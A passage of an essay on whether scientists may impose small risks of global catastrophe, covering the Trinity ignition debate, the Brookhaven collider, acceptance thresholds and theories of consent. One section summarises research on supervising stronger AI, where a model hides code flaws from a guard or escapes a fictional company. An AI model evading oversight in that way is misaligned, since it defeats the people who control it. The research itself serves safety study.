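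The most persuasive evidence for this defence is the trouble the scientists were having with the hydrogen bomb. The bomb was supposed to burn deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses far more easily than nitrogen. By February 1944, as Galison and Bernstein recount, people at Los Alamos feared that deuterium would lose heat too quickly to ignite, through the same inverse Compton effect that appears in the 1946 report. Physicists who could not see how to ignite a tank of deuterium had little reason to fear igniting the air. Bethe made this connection himself when he told Horgan that in 1942 the group had expected deuterium to ignite easily and only later found out how hard it was.

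Teller gave a less reassuring account soon after the test. On 31 October 1945 he wrote to Enrico Fermi that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere. He added that the risks had been greater at the first atomic test, because the scientists had been relying on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb and had a motive to make the earlier test look worse. But he had been the first to raise the question and had worked on the answer, and he was writing privately to a colleague who would have known if the claim was baseless.

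The historian Alex Wellerstein takes a position between Bethe and Ellsberg. In a comment printed in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023), he suggests that by 1991 Bethe was sick of the subject and probably played down the effort and the lingering concern of 1945. Wellerstein doesn't accept all of Ellsberg's argument, but he thinks Ellsberg showed that the idea was harder to dismiss at the time than Bethe remembered.

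That seems right. By July 1945 the scientists very likely knew that hot air would cool faster than it could burn and that their bomb was far too small. But they had no measurements of nitrogen fusion, and they may have had no finished report that an outsider could have checked. The only candidate is a 1943 report that historians know only from references.

### Conflicting testimony

The people who were there, or who talked to them, left very different accounts of how sure the scientists were.

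| Witness | Where the account appears | What he reportedly said or did |
|---|---|---|
| Compton | Pearl Buck's newspaper article, 1959 | He would have stopped the project if the chance were above about three in a million, and it came out slightly lower |
| Bethe | *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 1976 | Ignition was impossible and there was never any such probability |
| Fermi | Recollections of people at Trinity | He offered bets on whether the air would catch fire |
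| Fermi | Ellsberg's book, 2017 | He put the chance at ten percent |
| Hawkins | The official history, written in 1946 and 1947 | Science and common sense had ruled ignition out |
| Hawkins | Ellsberg's book, 2017 | The scientists never confirmed by calculation that the chance was zero |

Compton's figure is the most famous and probably the least reliable. Buck had no scientific training and was writing fourteen years after the test. Nautilus points out that many of Compton's remarks in her article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place. The number has also changed in the retelling. AI Impacts quotes Buck's sentence, which gives "three in one million", while Horgan gives one in three million, a ninth of that.

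Compton lived for three more years and never disputed the article. AI Impacts infers from this that he probably did set such a limit. He may have, but busy people often leave newspaper stories uncorrected.

It is also hard to see how anyone could have calculated the figure. Konopinski and his colleagues worked out a ratio of energy lost to energy gained, which is not a probability, whether it is 1.6 or a trillion. To get a probability from it, someone would have had to guess how likely the physics was to be wrong. Compton may have made that guess, but he was badly placed to do so if Bethe was right that he never saw the calculations. A result "slightly less" than the limit he had chosen in advance also looks more like embellishment than a finding. The limit itself is more believable, since a responsible man might well name one in conversation.

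In November 1975 H. C. Dudley, a radiation physicist, retold Buck's story in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* under the title "The Ultimate Catastrophe" and called for new calculations on modern computers. Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. There had never been a probability of three in a million, he wrote, because "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

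By then he had strong support. The Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, had already redone the calculations at the government's request. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975), by the laboratory's director, describes a simulated explosion of 375 megatons, more than ten thousand times the size of Trinity. His staff assumed that nitrogen fuses far more readily than it does, yet the reactions in the air soon stopped, after adding less than 2.5 percent to the explosion's energy. They also modelled a 500-megaton explosion in a sea with over a hundred times the real concentration of deuterium, where the reactions added only 0.006 percent. Other physicists had also measured how nitrogen nuclei fuse, and their results agreed well with the theory Bethe had relied on.

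Batzel was defending his own profession, and he was rude about Dudley, whose article also invoked "aether energy", but his rudeness doesn't affect the physics. His letter lists the 1946 report as declassified on 2 February 1973, a date other writers dispute.

Bethe was therefore right in 1976 that ignition was impossible. He might not have been able to say so as confidently in 1945, and his language grew firmer over the years. Soon after the war, according to Time, he told a Senate committee that it "seems extremely unlikely" that atomic bombs could ignite the air or the sea. In March 1946 he wrote that present bombs were "safe by enormous margins". His Senate remark may have been milder because he was considering bombs that nobody had built yet, and careful scientists ordinarily say "extremely unlikely" when they mean no.

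Fermi's bets are well documented. Bethe thought that Fermi did not believe in the danger and was trying to relieve the tension. The ten percent remark is much harder to interpret, because someone who offers odds as a joke has to name a number, and a listener could easily repeat that number years later without mentioning that it was a joke.

Fermi's conduct does not fit a sincere belief that the chance of catastrophe was ten percent. In October 1944, as Galison and Bernstein show, he recommended that the government pursue the hydrogen bomb in peacetime. In June 1945, a month before Trinity, he and Compton joined Oppenheimer and the physicist Ernest Lawrence in advising the secretary of war to develop thermonuclear weapons a thousand or more times as powerful as the planned atomic bombs. Neither Fermi nor Compton would have been likely to sign that advice if he seriously feared that the much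 smaller bomb in New Mexico might ignite the atmosphere. Fermi may still have felt some unease about unknown effects, as Toby Ord reports, but a physicist can feel that about any new experiment and think the chance of catastrophe is far below ten percent.

Neither side can easily rely on David Hawkins, a philosopher of science, because he seems to have supported both. His official history, in *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), was written in 1946 and 1947, according to its title page, but the laboratory did not distribute it until 1961. In a passage that Nautilus quotes, Hawkins wrote that energy losses would exceed gains "by a reasonable factor" at any temperature, and that the impossibility of ignition "was thus assured by science and common sense". Decades later, by Ellsberg's account, he insisted that the scientists had never shown the chance to be zero.

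The early text deserves more weight on what the scientists had concluded, because Hawkins wrote it within two years of the test, with the records and the people close at hand. But the two statements may not conflict, because he also wrote in the same passage that a "philosophic possibility" of destroying the Earth remained, since matter can in theory turn into energy. He could have believed both that the physicists had excluded every reaction they knew about and that no calculation could exclude the rest. Ellsberg took the second belief as an admission of a gamble, while Bethe would have taken it only as ordinary scientific modesty.

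### The chance of a mistake

Ellsberg's side has a more precise way to press the point. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argue that when experts calculate a very small chance of disaster, the chance that the experts have made a mistake can matter more than the number they calculated. The full chance of disaster has two parts:

*chance of disaster = (chance the calculation is sound × chance of disaster if it is sound) + (chance the calculation is flawed × chance of disaster if it is flawed)*

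Suppose a team calculates that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the world. Suppose also that one in a thousand such calculations contains a serious flaw, and that when it does, the real chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million (a thousandth of a thousandth), which makes the total risk about a thousand times what the team reported.

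Refining the same calculation would barely lower the total. If the team cut its figure from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the total would stay at about one in a million, because the chance of a flaw would be the same. To lower the total, the team needs to check the work or find a different argument that does not share the same weak points.

By this argument, Bethe's confidence in his own result could not by itself rule out the danger at Trinity. Good physicists make mistakes, as the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb did nine years after the test.

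Bethe would probably have replied that the last number in the example is far too high. A flaw in the calculation is dangerous only if it is enormous and in the wrong direction. If he had been wrong about nitrogen by a factor of a thousand, the world would still have been safe at a million degrees, and an error might just as easily have meant that the air was even harder to ignite. If only one serious flaw in a billion would have led to disaster, the second part of the sum falls from one in a million to one in a trillion.

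He had already answered several suspicions of this kind in his 1946 article. He denied that he was applying theory far beyond known conditions. The particles in air around a bomb have less energy than those physicists normally used in the laboratory, and he thought extrapolating down to low energies was much safer than extrapolating up to high ones. The greatest danger he could see was a resonance, a particular energy at which nuclei react unusually readily. Even allowing for the strongest possible resonance, he found the result many powers of ten short of a chain reaction.

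Bethe also had the second argument that Ord and his colleagues would ask for. The elements in air and water are abundant in stars, where they have been hotter than the air around an atomic bomb for billions of years. If they could react quickly at those temperatures, they would have done so there. Bethe admitted that this evidence was only supplementary, because astronomers worked out the temperatures inside stars partly from theory. But a mistake in a Los Alamos calculation would not have affected it.

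At the end of the article, he considered the possibility that theoretical physics itself was wrong at some point. He granted that some scientists might see a remote chance of this, but answered that everyone would agree the danger of atomic war was immeasurably greater. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it does not answer the objection, because a larger danger elsewhere doesn't give anyone permission to take a smaller risk. Testing the bomb also did not obviously make atomic war less likely.

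Bethe has the stronger case on the physics. Ord and his colleagues show that he could not honestly have reported a chance of exactly zero in 1945, but not that the chance was large enough to make the test reckless. Nobody has a good way to estimate how likely a disaster would have been if his argument was flawed. Their reasoning is a stronger objection to the project's procedure. When the main danger is an undetected mistake, the obvious precaution is to have someone with no stake in the project look for it, and there is no sign that anyone arranged this before Trinity. The weapons scientists were more careful in 1951, before the first test of a hydrogen bomb, when Teller asked a group under the physicist Gregory Breit to rework the question from first principles. According to Wellerstein's comment on Horgan's article, the group found some better methods and reached essentially the same conclusion.

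### Authority to build and authority to risk

The second defence is that even if the physicists still had some small doubt in July 1945, it was their job to deal with it. Neither the presidents nor Groves nor the secretary of war could have checked a calculation about nitrogen, so they relied on people who could, just as a government that orders a dam relies on engineers to decide how thick the wall should be. A project that sent every technical worry up to the president would never have finished anything, and more people die when a wartime project is delayed.

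The record offers some support for this defence. Officials in Washington asked about ignition, if Serber remembered correctly, and the scientists answered them, which is roughly how a government ought to supervise experts. The scientists could also reach the top of the government. In May 1945 Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise him on atomic policy, with Oppenheimer, Compton, Fermi and Lawrence as its scientific panel. According to Galison and Bernstein, Oppenheimer told a committee meeting on 31 May that a hydrogen bomb might explode with the force of up to 100 million tons of TNT. James Byrnes, the incoming secretary of state, took part in the discussion.

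The historians' account of that meeting mentions no warning about ignition. A defender can say the scientists had nothing to warn about because they had answered the question long before, but a critic can reply that a warning would have taken five minutes and that senior politicians were already listening to a talk about the power of future bombs.

Congressional approval gives the defence little support. According to Bryson (2024), in *Ch. 4. General Groves's Problem*, the government hid the project's budget almost entirely from Congress. Most of the members who voted for the money did not know it was for an atomic bomb, so their votes cannot show that they accepted any particular danger from one. Legislatures often approve secret military spending and trust the executive to use it properly. That may make the spending lawful, but it is a weak basis for saying that the people's representatives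 had agreed to the test.

The comparison with dam engineers also fails on the question of acceptable risk. Physicists can work out whether hot air cools faster than it burns, but their expertise gives them no special authority to decide how large a chance of killing everyone is acceptable. If Buck's story is true, Compton made that decision himself when he settled on three in a million. If Bethe is right, nobody needed to make it, because no real chance remained. The scientists could claim authority to decide alone only while the question was technical, so this defence works best for people who already accept Bethe's account.

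An order to build and test a weapon includes permission to take the usual risks, but normally only those that the person giving it could have had in mind. Roosevelt could have foreseen that the work might kill some of the people doing it. Similarly, a shipowner who tells a captain to deliver a cargo by Friday has accepted the risk of bad weather. If the captain then discovers that the cargo might blow up the harbour and the town behind it, the order no longer covers the voyage, and the captain should consult the owner.

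But if a sailor suggests that the cargo might explode and the ship's chemist shows within the hour that it cannot, the captain can sail. Bethe thought the scientists were in this position. According to Teller's account, they were somewhere in between, with a good argument that still relied on some long extrapolations. If Teller was right, they could easily have written Stimson a short note explaining the argument and its gaps.

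The note would have dealt with the complaint that the scientists acted without their own government's knowledge. It would have done less to justify the risk to people in other countries, because Roosevelt and Truman could delegate only the authority they had. Britain did have a say, because the agreement that Roosevelt and Churchill signed at Quebec in 1943 required British consent before the United States used the bomb against another country. Britain gave that consent in July 1945. No one had comparable authority to consent for Brazil or Switzerland.

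Defenders can reply that war always endangers outsiders. Countries at war mine shipping lanes and blockade ports without asking neutrals, and much of the neutral world stood to gain from an Allied victory. But a neutral government can protest against a minefield, keep its ships at home or demand compensation after the war. It could not protest against or avoid a danger it had never heard of, and if the catastrophe had happened, no one would have survived to be compensated. An American court might accept the president's orders as a complete defence of the test, but a farmer in Brazil, whose safety depended entirely on Bethe having got the physics right, had no reason to accept them.

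## The view that a small enough chance is acceptable

Some people think scientists may take a small enough chance of catastrophe without asking the public, for the same reason that people may take everyday risks. People expose strangers to small risks all day, and ordinary life would stop if they needed permission each time. A woman who drives past a school at the legal speed has a tiny chance of killing a child, and nobody expects her to ask the parents first. On this view, if the chance that the Trinity test would ignite the atmosphere was low enough, a farmer in Brazil had no more complaint against the scientists than the parents have against the driver.

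Ellsberg's limit of zero cannot be a general rule, even for the chance of ending the world, because almost any act carries some such chance. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström points out that crossing a street could set off a chain of events that ends in a global disaster, much as wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to a world war. In *Might a laboratory experiment now being planned destroy planet Earth* (2001), the physicist Francesco Calogero says that every breath has some probability of ending the world.

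Anyone who thinks some chance of catastrophe is acceptable needs an *acceptance threshold*, the highest probability at which a decision-maker would still go ahead. Compton's was about three in a million, if Pearl Buck reported him correctly.

### Expected deaths

A simple way to judge a threshold is to work out how many deaths it amounts to on average:

*expected deaths = probability of the catastrophe × number of people it would kill*

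About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all comes to about 7,000 expected deaths. With 8 billion people alive today, a one-in-a-million chance comes to 8,000. These figures are averages, since either everyone would die or no one would. If a million planets like ours took that one-in-a-million gamble, about one would lose all its people, an average of 8,000 deaths per planet.

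AI Impacts notes that, for each individual, three in a million is roughly the risk of a single parachute jump. The total number of expected deaths is large because everyone on Earth has to take that risk.

Whether 7,000 expected deaths are too many depends on the benefit. A general in 1945 might have accepted them to end the war a few weeks sooner. Häggström calls 8,000 "an awful lot of corpses" for one technical product. Compton apparently allowed a small chance of catastrophe, although he told Buck that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind", which sounds like a refusal to take any chance.

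The totals become far larger if they include people who would never be born. Häggström uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's cautious estimate of ten million billion future people on Earth. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction then amounts to ten billion expected deaths, more than the number of people now alive.

Bostrom also has much higher estimates, which count people in space colonies and minds running on computers. Some are so high that a chance of one in a million trillion trillion would still amount to trillions of expected deaths. Taken literally, those estimates would rule out even everyday actions such as crossing the street.

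Many philosophers distrust decisions based on multiplying the chance of an outcome by its stakes. Suppose a stranger promises to save a trillion lives by magic if you hand over your wallet. You are almost certain he is lying. If you refuse because the chance is too small, he can promise to save a trillion trillion instead. If you always decide by multiplying, he can eventually name a number that obliges you to pay. The puzzle resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth believing in God.

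Ignoring every chance below some cut-off doesn't work well either, because someone could divide a serious risk into a thousand small ones and ignore each of them. Häggström gives expected deaths serious weight, but he will not declare a risk forbidden on that calculation alone. He also now thinks it is impractical to bring future generations into the argument, since the danger to people alive now is reason enough to worry.

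These doubts weaken the figure of 7,000 much less than they weaken the trillions, because safety regulators routinely deal with chances of one in a million and the population of the Earth is not speculative.

### The Brookhaven collider

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes gold nuclei together to recreate the matter that existed just after the Big Bang. Worried readers wrote to a magazine that had covered the collider, and one asked whether it might create black holes that would swallow the Earth. According to Scientific American's *The Safety of Strangelets*, the physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed that idea in his published reply but raised another possibility, the strangelet. In July the London *Sunday Times* ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". Physics World's *Newspaper heightens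 collider fears* (1999) reported the laboratory's reply that there was "no chance" of disaster.

Ordinary nuclei are made of two kinds of quark, up and down. A strangelet, which nobody has ever seen, would also contain a third kind, strange quarks. It would be dangerous only if it could form in a collision, was stable even as a small lump and carried a negative charge. It would then attract ordinary nuclei, which are positive, and absorb them one after another. By one estimate, this could turn the whole Earth into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

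Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to look into the danger. They finished by the end of September, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). In their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (1999), Busza, Jaffe and their colleagues found that theory alone ruled out the danger, because several separate arguments would all have to be wrong for a disaster to be possible.

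They also looked for evidence that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon for about five billion years. The Moon has survived vastly more collisions between heavy nuclei than the collider would produce in its planned ten years. This puts an upper limit on the chance of a catastrophe, but the limit depends on which of the Moon's collisions resemble those in the collider. The revised version of the report, from 2000, gives four limits. The last column below shows each limit multiplied by the six billion people then alive.

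| Collisions on the Moon taken as comparable | Highest chance of catastrophe over ten years | Expected deaths at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| Iron with iron, at lower energies | 1 in 50 billion | about 0.1 |
| Iron with iron, at the collider's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Gold with iron, at lower energies | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Gold with iron, at the collider's energy | no useful limit | no useful limit |

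Busza and colleagues preferred the first row because they expected lower energies to be better at producing strangelets and thought iron was a fair substitute for gold. The last row is closest to what the collider would do.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, three physicists working with CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, wrote their own assessment, *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999). They noticed a possible gap in the argument from the Moon. A strangelet made there might move so fast that it would break up at its next collision, but at Brookhaven two beams would meet head-on, which might leave a strangelet intact and almost at rest.

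They turned instead to cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into star-forming gas and later consume some of the stars, probably in explosions resembling supernovas. Astronomers see only a few supernovas per galaxy every thousand years. The three calculated from this that at most one collision in ten billion billion could produce a dangerous strangelet. The collider would cause about 200 billion collisions in ten years, so the chance of disaster was at most one in fifty million. They called this "a safe and stringent upper bound".

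Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, disagreed. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he multiplied one in fifty million by six billion people and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that the government would never have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public. De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. Kent replied that people usually treat a gamble with lives as at least as bad as the certain loss of the expected number, which is also why they buy insurance.

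He also found that both groups had misread their own results. Dar and colleagues had written that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. But at the highest chance their limit allowed, the collider would have made about one dangerous strangelet by then. The Brookhaven physicists had written in their original version that two of their weaker limits left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent worked out that one of these allowed a chance of about one in 10,000 of destroying the Earth. The Moon's survival showed that the chance of disaster was not high, and he later guessed that they had taken this to mean it was negligible.

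After Kent complained, they removed the phrase and wrote in the new version, "We do not attempt to decide what is an acceptable upper limit". They conceded that no limit based purely on observation was fully satisfactory, because a strangelet might last long enough to do harm on Earth but decay in space before it reached a star. They based their case on theory instead.

Kent considered this an adequate scientific response, but the politics troubled him. As he understood it, the government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the original version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the uncorrected text.

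The collider may never have posed any risk, since an upper limit shows only how large the risk could be. Kent himself wrote that the risk was exactly zero if current theory was correct. According to CERN's *Safety of the LHC*, experience with the collider since it started in 2000 has borne out the arguments against strangelets. The physicists were right about strangelets but careless about how small a chance of destroying the Earth is small enough, which is not a question about physics.

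### Kent's stricter limits

Kent based his own threshold on an existing safety rule. Britain's radiation protection board required the operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below one in a million per year. He assumed that a typical accident of this kind would kill about five people. The world's population is roughly a billion times larger, so he reasoned that the acceptable chance of killing everyone should be at least a billion times smaller, or at most one in a quadrillion (a one followed by fifteen zeros) per year.

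Kent then included future lives in the calculation. If ten billion people are alive at any time, each lives for a hundred years, and humanity lasts the billion years that the Earth has left, the total number of people will be ten million times the number alive at once. This lowers the threshold by another factor of ten million, to one in ten billion trillion per year. He admitted that this step was controversial, partly because it is hard to say who suffers the loss if people are never born.

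Compton's three in a million is three billion times even the looser of these limits. Probably no single calculation could meet that limit, in 1945 or today, because the chance of a mistake in the calculation, which Ord and his colleagues stressed, is too high. Kent had raised the same worry in an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, where he called even a one-in-a-million chance of error "alarmingly high" when the world is at stake.

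One objection to Kent is that he counts the possible harm from a risk but leaves out the benefits of taking it. He accepted part of this. But Brookhaven had said that there was no risk worth mentioning, and the benefits don't affect whether that is true. It had not argued that its discoveries would be worth a small chance of disaster.

Others compare the risk with natural ones. An asteroid large enough to end human life hits the Earth about once in a hundred million years. Calogero suggested that a worthwhile project could acceptably add a risk ten thousand times smaller than that, or one in a trillion per year. Kent did not see why one danger should excuse another. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people every year, he wrote, would get little sympathy for pointing out that far more die of natural causes.

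Kent's main proposal was that people should agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposed a risky experiment, study well in advance whether the experiment met them, and include experts with no stake in it. Brookhaven did none of this. Marburger chose the panel after a newspaper scare, when the machine was almost ready. The CERN assessment was more independent, since CERN might well have gained from a delay at Brookhaven, as *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* observes. But CERN was also planning a similar experiment. Calogero wanted two teams, one to assess the danger objectively and the other to try its hardest to prove the experiment dangerous.

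### Aaronson's Faust parameter

In 2023 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then spending a year on safety research at OpenAI, wrote in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that he would accept some chance of existential catastrophe from AI in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He called the largest chance he would accept his "Faust parameter", after the scholar of legend who sold his soul for knowledge, and said it "might be as high as 0.02", or 2 percent.

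Some readers confused the Faust parameter, the probability of catastrophe he would accept, with his p(doom), his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. His p(doom) was also about 2 percent. He joked in *On being wrong about AI* that he had reached it by averaging the 50 percent his most worried friends would consider sane and the 0.1 percent his other friends would.

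Aaronson also had reasons besides knowledge for going ahead. He thought that even without AI, humanity faced a much higher than 2 percent chance of catastrophe this century from nuclear war, climate change or the collapse of ecosystems. He also thought AI was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity as in ending it.

This is a better argument than the comparison with asteroids, because AI might reduce the other dangers. If humanity faced a 10 percent chance of extinction without AI, and AI cut that to 5 percent but added a 2 percent risk of its own, people would be safer with it. But they would be safer still if they could wait ten years and build the same AI at a tenth of the risk.

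Risking catastrophe for the sake of knowledge is harder to defend when the risk is accepted on other people's behalf. A 2 percent chance of killing everyone comes to 160 million expected deaths, and it is more than 6,000 times the chance that Compton reportedly accepted during a world war. A bus driver with three children may not want answers to the greatest questions badly enough to take that risk, even if Aaronson does.

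### One release after another

Someone who accepts a 2 percent chance still has to say what it applies to. Häggström, writing just before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, warned against applying it to each new model separately. If OpenAI may take a 2 percent chance with GPT-5, it can presumably do the same with GPT-6, and its competitors can do so with their own models. The chance that humanity survives *n* such releases is then 0.98ⁿ, which is about 82 percent after ten releases, just below half after 35, and about 13 percent after a hundred.

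This calculation assumes that each release carries an independent risk. That may be too pessimistic if the danger depends mostly on one unknown fact, such as whether a common training method is safe, because surviving the first ten releases would then be good evidence that the next will be safe too. But the assumption could also be too optimistic, since later models are more capable and a mistake with them could do more harm.

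Aaronson was talking about AI as a whole, so the objection does not refute his 2 percent figure, but that total has to be divided among releases. With 35 releases and equal shares, each could carry only about a one in 1,750 chance of catastrophe. The companies compete with one another, and none has the authority to tell the others how much of the total they may use.

### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI safety, wants AI companies to start by calculating the "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", he said in The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). He put the probability at 90 percent for a highly advanced AI, and hoped that a figure agreed by several companies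 would create the political will for global safety rules.

The research behind this call is narrower than readers might assume from the headline number. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied one proposed way of controlling very capable AI, in which a trusted weaker system supervises a stronger one, which then supervises a still stronger one, and so on. Tegmark was one of the paper's four authors. The team had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting away with something. In one, the Houdini hides a flaw in a computer program and the Guard inspects the code. In another, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company.

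From the results, they estimated how a Guard's chances change as the gap in ability grows. They then calculated the chance that every link in the chain of supervision would hold. For a gap that in chess would leave the weaker player winning about one game in eleven, the calculated chance was 51.7 percent in a debating game, 13.5 percent in the party game Mafia, 10 percent in the hidden-flaw game and 9.4 percent in the escape game. The chances were lower for larger gaps.

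Tegmark's 90 percent is close to the failure rate in the last two games. But these figures are the chance that one method of supervision fails against an AI already trying to beat it. They do not include the chance that an AI would try, or any other safeguards a company might have. Engels and colleagues also acknowledge that acting out an escape is very different from escaping. The wide spread between games suggests that nobody can yet calculate a Compton constant confidently. The name is also awkward, because Compton probably never calculated his own number. Bethe suggested to Kent in 2000 that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

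The paper does give examples of limits set in advance. American regulators require aircraft to have fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours of flight, and nuclear reactors to have less than a one-in-10,000 chance of core damage per year. AI companies write their own safety frameworks, and Tegmark's proposal would not change that. A company that calculated a 1 percent chance of losing control would still have to decide whether that was acceptable.

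### Who chooses the number

The thresholds in this debate run from Kent's one in ten billion trillion per year to Aaronson's one in fifty. The people who proposed them disagree much less about the facts than about how much future people count, how much knowledge is worth and how cautious to be when everyone is at risk, and more research will not settle those questions. Kent objected to letting the limit depend on the personal standards of whichever scientists a laboratory happens to consult. Outside risk experts would make the process less biased, but they have no more right than Compton had to decide what chance of death strangers should accept.

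The everyday examples help less with this than they first seem to. The woman driving past the school may impose a small risk without asking because other people have already decided how large it can be. Public authorities set the speed limit, parents can campaign to lower it, and the police can stop her if she exceeds it. No one had set a limit on the risk of ending the world in 1945 or in 1999.

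Calogero raised the problem of consent immediately after proposing his figure of one in a trillion. He wrote that the American president, Congress and courts would make the final decision in any dispute over the Brookhaven collider, because Americans had paid for it. He asked whether it was fair that the rest of the world, which a catastrophe would also destroy, had no say.

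## The view that those exposed to the risk must agree to it

Calogero asked whether it was fair that the rest of the world had no say about the Brookhaven collider. On one view it was unfair, because nobody may put other people's lives at risk unless they agree. Medicine already works this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that one patient with no medical training can veto some treatments that many expert physicians want to give. Ellsberg's objection to Trinity is most appealing when it extends this protection to everyone on Earth.

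But it is hard to explain why it is wrong to expose someone to a danger that never harms them, and even harder to explain how billions of people could agree to such a danger.

### Wrongs without injuries

Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, held that a man acts wrongly if he points a revolver with one loaded chamber at a sleeping person and pulls the trigger, even if the gun does not fire, the sleeper never finds out and no harm is done. She pointed out that people often prefer a minor injury to a small chance of death, but that this does not make the chance of death an injury in itself.

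She was less sure that the man with the revolver violates the sleeper's right. If people have a right against every risk, somebody who throws a log onto a road wrongs the neighbour who walks there, and also a man in Hong Kong who might have changed his plans, flown in and tripped over it. Limiting the right to high risks means someone has to say how high, and the log might cause anything from a bruise to a broken neck. She settled for the simpler explanation that the man exposed the sleeper to a high risk of death and nothing in the circumstances justified it.

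That does not help Ellsberg much, because the scientists had a serious reason for the test and most of them thought the risk was tiny. He needs to explain how imposing even a very small risk can wrong people. Smith (2024) comes closer to explaining this in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*. He imagines that the man picks his revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which holds a bullet. If each has six chambers, the chance of a death is one in 600,000. Even so, no amount of enjoyment would justify pulling the trigger, and a bystander could rightly use force to stop him.

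Yet making toast also puts other people at risk. A toaster might start a fire that kills the neighbours, at odds that Smith puts in the billions to one, and nobody may use force to stop someone from making toast. The size of the risk doesn't explain why the game is different, because with enough empty revolvers it would be safer than making toast but still wrong. The man's intentions don't explain it either. If his toaster is broken and a stranger offers him a slice of toast for playing the game, he plays only to get the toast, and he is hardly any better than before.

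Smith's solution is to separate how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be. A gun firing in Russian roulette is normal, because someone loaded it and the loaded chamber came up, whereas a toaster burns down the house next door only if something malfunctions. By this test Trinity resembles the toaster case, since the air could have ignited only if the physicists had missed something. That may not be reassuring, however, because the malfunction would have killed everyone.

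McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, accepts that people may impose some risks without consent. By Smith's account, he thinks that imposing any risk on others infringes a right, even the risk from making toast, but that a good enough reason can justify the infringement. For example, someone who suddenly falls ill may take another person's drug to save his own life if there is no time to ask. Critics reply that a right must be worth very little if the wish for toast can outweigh it. McCarthy's view does suit emergencies, though, such as the one scientists thought they faced in 1942, when they feared a German bomb.

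The legal philosopher John Oberdiek judges a risk by how a reasonable person would assess the evidence, and he thinks people must take reasonable care to investigate before they act, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. He would therefore not excuse the scientists just because igniting the atmosphere turned out to be impossible. Someone who fires a gun without checking it is not excused by finding out afterwards that it was empty. The case against the scientists depends on how carefully they had checked by July 1945, whatever physicists know now.

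Oberdiek's account of what the victim loses is less convincing. He says a risk removes some of a person's options, as traps do on land where she might walk. A reviewer in Jotwell objects that a danger she never hears of, and which never materialises, may leave her options unchanged. If the people exposed to Trinity lost a choice, it was the choice to object, because the test was kept secret from them.

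### Why a gain to others is not enough

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) pictured a boundary around each person that marks out their rights. "Voluntary consent opens the border for crossings", he wrote. He then asked why others should not be free to cross it without consent if they pay for the damage, since the victim would end up no worse off and somebody else would be better off.

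One of his answers was that this divides the gain unfairly. Full compensation only puts the victim back where he started, so the person who crossed the boundary keeps the entire profit. If they had negotiated beforehand, the victim could have asked for a share. Another was that money cannot make up for some injuries. He also thought that such a system would make people afraid. Someone may think a neighbour lucky to have collected $2,000 for a broken arm, but if a stranger tells him that his own arm may be next, for the same sum, he will spend the month afraid.

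Nozick thought the fear would remain even if the attackers also paid their victims to keep quiet. People would know that they lived under a system that allowed such attacks, and with every report suppressed, they could not tell how likely an attack was.

A person who gives up a dangerous activity does not always deserve compensation. Nozick wrote that if a manufacturer wants to use a cheap process that might kill his neighbors, they surely need not pay him for the profits he loses when they stop him. The scientists would have given up something of great value to the United States by calling off the test, but that would not have shown that everyone else had a duty to bear the risk.

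But Nozick did not want to forbid every crossing of a person's rights without consent, because sometimes nobody can tell in advance who the victim will be, and sometimes finding and asking everyone would cost more than the project is worth. Small risks gave him the most trouble, because he belonged to a tradition in which stealing even a pin violates someone's rights, so he could not easily dismiss a small expected loss as trivial. He found it "difficult to imagine a principled way" for that tradition to determine which probabilities of harm are too high.

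### One refusal in eight billion

Häggström draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson to explain the main difficulty. If everyone affected by a project can refuse it, in practice no large project can go ahead. If they cannot refuse, Hansson thinks it is wrong to call the procedure informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

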